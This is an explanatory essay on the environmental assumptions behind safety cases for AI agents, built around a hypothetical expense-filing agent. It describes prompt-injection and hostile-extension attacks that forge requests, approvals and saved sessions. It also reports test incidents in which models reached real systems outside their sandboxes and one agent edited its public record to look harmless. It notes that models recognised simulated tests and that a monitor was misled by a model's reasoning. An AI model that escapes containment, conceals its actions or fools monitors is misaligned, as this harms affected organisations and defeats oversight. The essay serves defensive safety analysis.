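- A defeater is a reason why a claim might not hold despite the evidence.

An argument usually also needs a side-claim stating the condition under which a step in the argument works. Suppose the company tests the agent on 500 old hotel claims and finds no errors. To conclude that the agent will file new claims correctly, the company needs the side-claim that the old claims resemble the new ones and the test conditions resemble those of real use.

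Assumptions about an agent's environment mostly enter a safety case through side-claims, which authors can easily leave unsupported. Goemans and colleagues openly leave three side-claims without evidence. One is true by definition, because every cyberattack is either conventional or novel. The other two are claims that the authors have thought of every way a test could mislead.

### The 2024 template

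The template supports the claim that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer first lists ways an attacker might use the model, such as helping someone with no technical training find flaws in critical national infrastructure. It then chooses test tasks that stand in for these uses, runs the model on them and compares the model's scores with people's.

This is an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system can't do something even without safeguards. A control argument is that the safeguards prevent the system from doing it, and a trustworthiness argument is that the system could do it but consistently won't.

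The template says fairly little about the agent's environment. It says that tests should reflect real-world conditions and that a full safety case should specify how people will access the model. The developer should also watch for new kinds of attack after release and revise the case if they appear. The template always assumes that the attacker is someone using the model and never considers attacks from another program running alongside it.

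That was a reasonable choice for a template about what a model could help people do, but it makes the template a poor guide for the expense agent. Filing a false expense claim takes no unusual skill, so evidence that a model is bad at hacking does not show whether a browser extension could get it to file one.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026), they praise the safety case as unusually explicit but report that it doesn't describe the system or its surroundings well enough.

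The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. The difference matters because tools and accumulated context might give a deployed agent abilities that the tested model lacked. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", without saying which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose oversight. That term might have covered all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes Android and Chrome.

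It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or had published it only as research. The gaps would be much less serious in a research paper.

A review can also lead to changes in the argument. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then issued an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anyone relying on such a review needs to know which version of the argument it covers.

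### A coding agent at an imaginary robot company

The most detailed public example of a safety case for an agent is in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026). It concerns an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people and which wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for its products. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm includes any death or a loss of more than $10 million.

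The case draws a boundary around what it assures. Inside are the agent as RobotCorp has configured it, the checks on its code, the robots' physical safeguards and the monitoring of other company systems. The case relies on several other things without assuring them:

- the Gemini agent as Google supplies it
- the internet and the wider network
- RobotCorp's corporate functions
- laws and regulators
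- the person who makes the decision.

This is much clearer than "internal deployment". However, neither list includes the other programs on the developers' computers, such as editor plug-ins and tool servers.

Barrett and colleagues divide the permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 equally between harm that involves human malice, such as an attack by a hostile tool server, and harm that doesn't, so each gets 1 in 20,000. They then divide the second share equally between the agent's mistakes and its "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of its own goals. They leave malice and mistakes to separate safety cases that they did not write, so they offer no argument for three-quarters of the permitted risk.

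An attack that misleads the agent is also hard to classify, because it combines a person's malice with an agent's mistake. In their safety case, Barrett and colleagues classify mixed causes by whichever one dominates, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested this rule. When they compared their case with British government guidance on insider threats, they were surprised that the case didn't consider an agent giving a hostile outsider access to company systems. In a real project, they write, that omission might mean the team had focused on the wrong risks.

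The RobotCorp safety case treats the coding agent as an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows the whole review process. But it assumes the agent can't alter the system that checks the code or the record that traces each change. Malware with administrator rights might be able to alter both, and the case explicitly excludes full assurance of RobotCorp's cybersecurity from its scope.

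Most of the evidence the safety case calls for has not been gathered, so the case supports only a decision to fund more work. It is a useful example of method, but it does not show that any agent is safe.

Barrett and colleagues had hoped to reuse DeepMind's case as a component, as a carmaker uses a supplier's safety documents. One obstacle was that DeepMind's argument relied on oversight inside DeepMind. "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment," they write. They recommend that developers supply each model with conditions of use, as makers of railway and car components do. The conditions would state the assumptions the safety claim depends on and what the customer must do to keep them true.

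### How often do developers state their assumptions?

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI assessed 12 AI companies' frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company states the assumptions that its assurance processes need in order to work. These processes are ways of showing that a model is safe when security and misuse safeguards are not enough. Ten of the companies scored 10% or less on this criterion (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

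Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%. In its framework, the company acknowledges that such processes depend on assumptions, for example about how a model tends to behave, but doesn't list them for each process.

The scores measure what companies published, and a company may do more in practice. The criterion also concerns loss of control over a model, so a company could score 100% without mentioning browser extensions. But customers need the assumptions behind a developer's safety claim in writing to tell whether the claim applies on their own laptops.

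### A specification that lists what it trusts

Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), a specification from February 2026, is much more open about its assumptions. It describes software that checks each of an agent's actions before the action happens. The software keeps track of the user's original request and of what the agent has read since. It can therefore block an email to an outsider after the agent has opened customer records, even if the agent normally has permission to do both. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, sorts the surroundings by how far AARM trusts them:

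| Level of trust | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Trusted | AARM itself, cryptography and keys, the policies and the process for writing them, the operating system, the network, the hardware |
| Partly trusted | Tools, human approvers |
| Untrusted | The model, the agent framework, users' prompts, tool results, documents, the agent's memory |

The published assumptions of AgenticOS serve the same purpose. The company can use such a list to see where its own situation differs. For instance, if AARM ran on the employee's laptop under the employee's account, malware under that account might be able to alter it, and Errico warns that compromising AARM undermines every guarantee. The company could instead run AARM on a separate server, but AARM would then monitor only the tool calls that pass through that server and would miss the agent's direct web requests, shell commands and changes to local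 files.

AARM lists users' prompts as untrusted, yet it judges whether an action is suspicious partly by comparing it with the user's original request. A request forged by a browser extension could therefore mislead AARM, just as it could mislead the classifier in Claude in Chrome. AARM's fixed prohibitions would still apply.

Errico also acknowledges that AARM only partly addresses "environmental manipulation", in which an attacker changes the files or replies the agent takes as fact. He leaves the rest to protections elsewhere in the company's infrastructure.

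### Eight assumptions about the surroundings

A safety case for an agent that uses tools generally depends on at least eight assumptions about the agent's environment. Each has failed in at least one product, test or real attack.

| Assumption | What goes wrong if it is false | A finding against it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions come from their apparent source | The agent faithfully serves the wrong person | In Weizman's test, Claude Desktop accepted a website script's messages as the user's |
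| Observations are true | Sound reasoning leads to a harmful result | All five phone agents that Zhang and colleagues tested tried to log in on a fake screen |
| Tools do what they say and stay that way | The review at installation no longer applies | The fake Postmark server was harmless for fifteen versions, then copied users' mail |
| The action carried out is the one chosen | The model's good choices don't determine what happens | Qian and colleagues redirected single taps to a different app every time |
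| Approvals come from a person | Approval stops being a safeguard | Manifold found that Claude in Chrome treated a script's click as the user's |
| Records are unaltered | Nobody can reliably detect or investigate errors | Li and colleagues got three coding agents to accept a forged message in a saved session |
| Credentials are not shared | Limits on the agent don't limit others who use its accounts | Silverfort found that any process running as the user could read Claude Code's login |
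| Tests resemble deployment | Test results may not apply to real use | Test machines used by Anthropic had internet access that nobody knew about |

The first six make up environmental integrity. The seventh concerns what other programs can do in the agent's name, and the eighth concerns the evidence.

These findings show that a safety case needs a reason to believe each assumption in the setting it covers. They don't show that the assumptions usually fail, since most come from researchers who were trying to cause failures, and vendors have fixed some of the flaws.

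### A safety case for the expense agent

Suppose the company claims that it pays for a hotel stay only if the employee asked for the payment, the amount matches the receipt and the employee approved that amount. The agent works as in the earlier expense example, except that the employee types the request into the AI vendor's web page, which controls the agent and also shows the approval box.

The company could break its claim into eight premises. The last column of the table covers the case where the note-taking extension is hostile and can change any web page.

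| Premise | Evidence the company might offer | With the hostile extension |
|---|---|---|
| The employee made the request | The employee's login | **Fails:** the extension can type a request |
| The receipt is the one the hotel sent | The mail provider's checks on the sender | Holds: the connector doesn't use the browser |
| The exchange rate is correct | A second source of rates | Holds |
| The agent enters the right amount | Tests on 500 old claims | Holds |
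| The expense site receives what the agent entered | An encrypted connection to the site | **Fails:** the extension changes the form before the browser encrypts it |
| The employee approved that amount | A click on the approval box | **Fails:** the extension can click the box or change the figure in it |
| The log would reveal a wrong payment | The host program's log | **Fails in part:** the log shows what the agent entered, not what the site received |
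| The tests resemble real use | Tests on a standard company laptop | **Fails:** the test laptop had no hostile extension |

All of the company's evidence could still be true: the employee logged in, the connection was encrypted, somebody or something clicked the box, and the agent made no errors in 500 tests. But the evidence no longer supports the premises, because each inference from the evidence to a premise assumed that the browser was trustworthy.

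The failures also happen together, which matters if the company puts numbers on them. Suppose it estimates a 1% chance that the request is forged, a 1% chance that the form changes on its way to the site and a 1% chance that the approval is false. If these were independent, all three would happen together once in a million claims:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

But a single extension can cause all three. If 1% of the company's laptops had such an extension, the chance of all three on a randomly chosen laptop would be about 1 in 100, or 10,000 times as high. In the RobotCorp case, Barrett and colleagues' argument for the code checks works only if no two checks can fail for the same reason.

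The company could repair its safety case by moving approval to the employee's phone, as described earlier. The extension could then no longer supply the approval, but the phone would become part of the trusted computing base.

Alternatively, the company could add a condition of use that the agent runs only in a browser profile without extensions, and enforce it with device-management software. The real setting would then also be closer to the test setting.

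A third option is to make a narrower claim. If the expense site pays only into the payroll account on file, the company can argue that no stranger will receive the money, even if the extension is hostile. That argument requires no assumptions about the browser, as long as nobody can change the payroll account on the expense site. The payment restriction would not prevent overpayments to the employee.

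### When the test setting was not what the testers believed

Several incidents in 2026, all during tests of hacking ability, showed how hard it can be to know the conditions of a test.

In four such tests, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and the models gained access to real organisations' systems. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew until extra monitoring revealed it in July, although one incident dated from January. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access.

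Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had started looking because OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several of its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barrett and colleagues cite the OpenAI incident as evidence that AI systems may break out of sandboxes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also points out. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It expected agents to use the internet to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, they instead took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

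Other parts of AISI's test also differed from the plan. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. An agent also edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, so that record was unreliable.

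The developers' filters against misuse were off in the Anthropic and AISI tests, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often an expense agent would misbehave. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But a safety case that cited any of these tests would have described the setting wrongly. A test meant to measure what a model can do without the internet doesn't measure that if the internet is available.

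Repeating a test in a better-controlled setting creates a different problem, because the model may recognise that the setting is simulated. In Anthropic's simulation of its most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The result therefore doesn't show what they would do if they believed the surroundings were real. Anthropic says it is an open research problem to build tests that represent a system's behaviour in deployment.

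A wrong belief about the environment can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed.

### Do these assumptions belong to ordinary IT security?

A developer could reasonably object that a safety case for an agent shouldn't have to cover the whole laptop. Companies already have people who manage extensions, passwords and software updates, and no safety case could assure every program on a machine. The incidents give this objection some support. Anthropic believes its own would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Barrett and colleagues think the OpenAI incident looks more like a security engineering problem than a new conceptual one.

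The objection works for assumptions that an IT team can turn into rules and check. For example, the team can verify that the agent's browser has no unapproved extensions, that each tool server runs in its own sandbox, and that a test machine has no route to the internet.

Other assumptions are harder to hand over to the IT team, because its tools may not detect when an assumption fails. An approved currency server breaks no access rule when it returns a false rate, and neither does a mail connector when it sends a message the model chose after reading another server's tool description. An extension that changes the expense form may be using a permission that the company granted for good reason.

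Two groups can also each leave a threat to the other. Some vendors exclude attackers who already run code as the user. Errico leaves attacks on the infrastructure to others, and Barrett and colleagues leave out full assurance of cybersecurity. If the company's IT team then assumes the vendor has made the agent safe to use alongside browser extensions, nobody has dealt with hostile extensions.

Ordinary IT can also fail without an attacker. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. A safety case that relies on security software inherits the risk of such failures.

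AISI and Anthropic both concluded that neither the environment nor the model should be the only protection. AISI writes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries." Anthropic wants Claude to behave appropriately when other layers of defence fail. In a safety case, containment and the model's behaviour would be separate arguments for the same claim, and whoever writes the case would have to show that one failure couldn't defeat both.

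For the expense agent, the company could assign each assumption to someone who can check it. The IT team could enforce the rule on extensions and confirm that test laptops match the ones employees use. The finance department could compare exchange rates with a second source and check the agent's log against the claims the site received.
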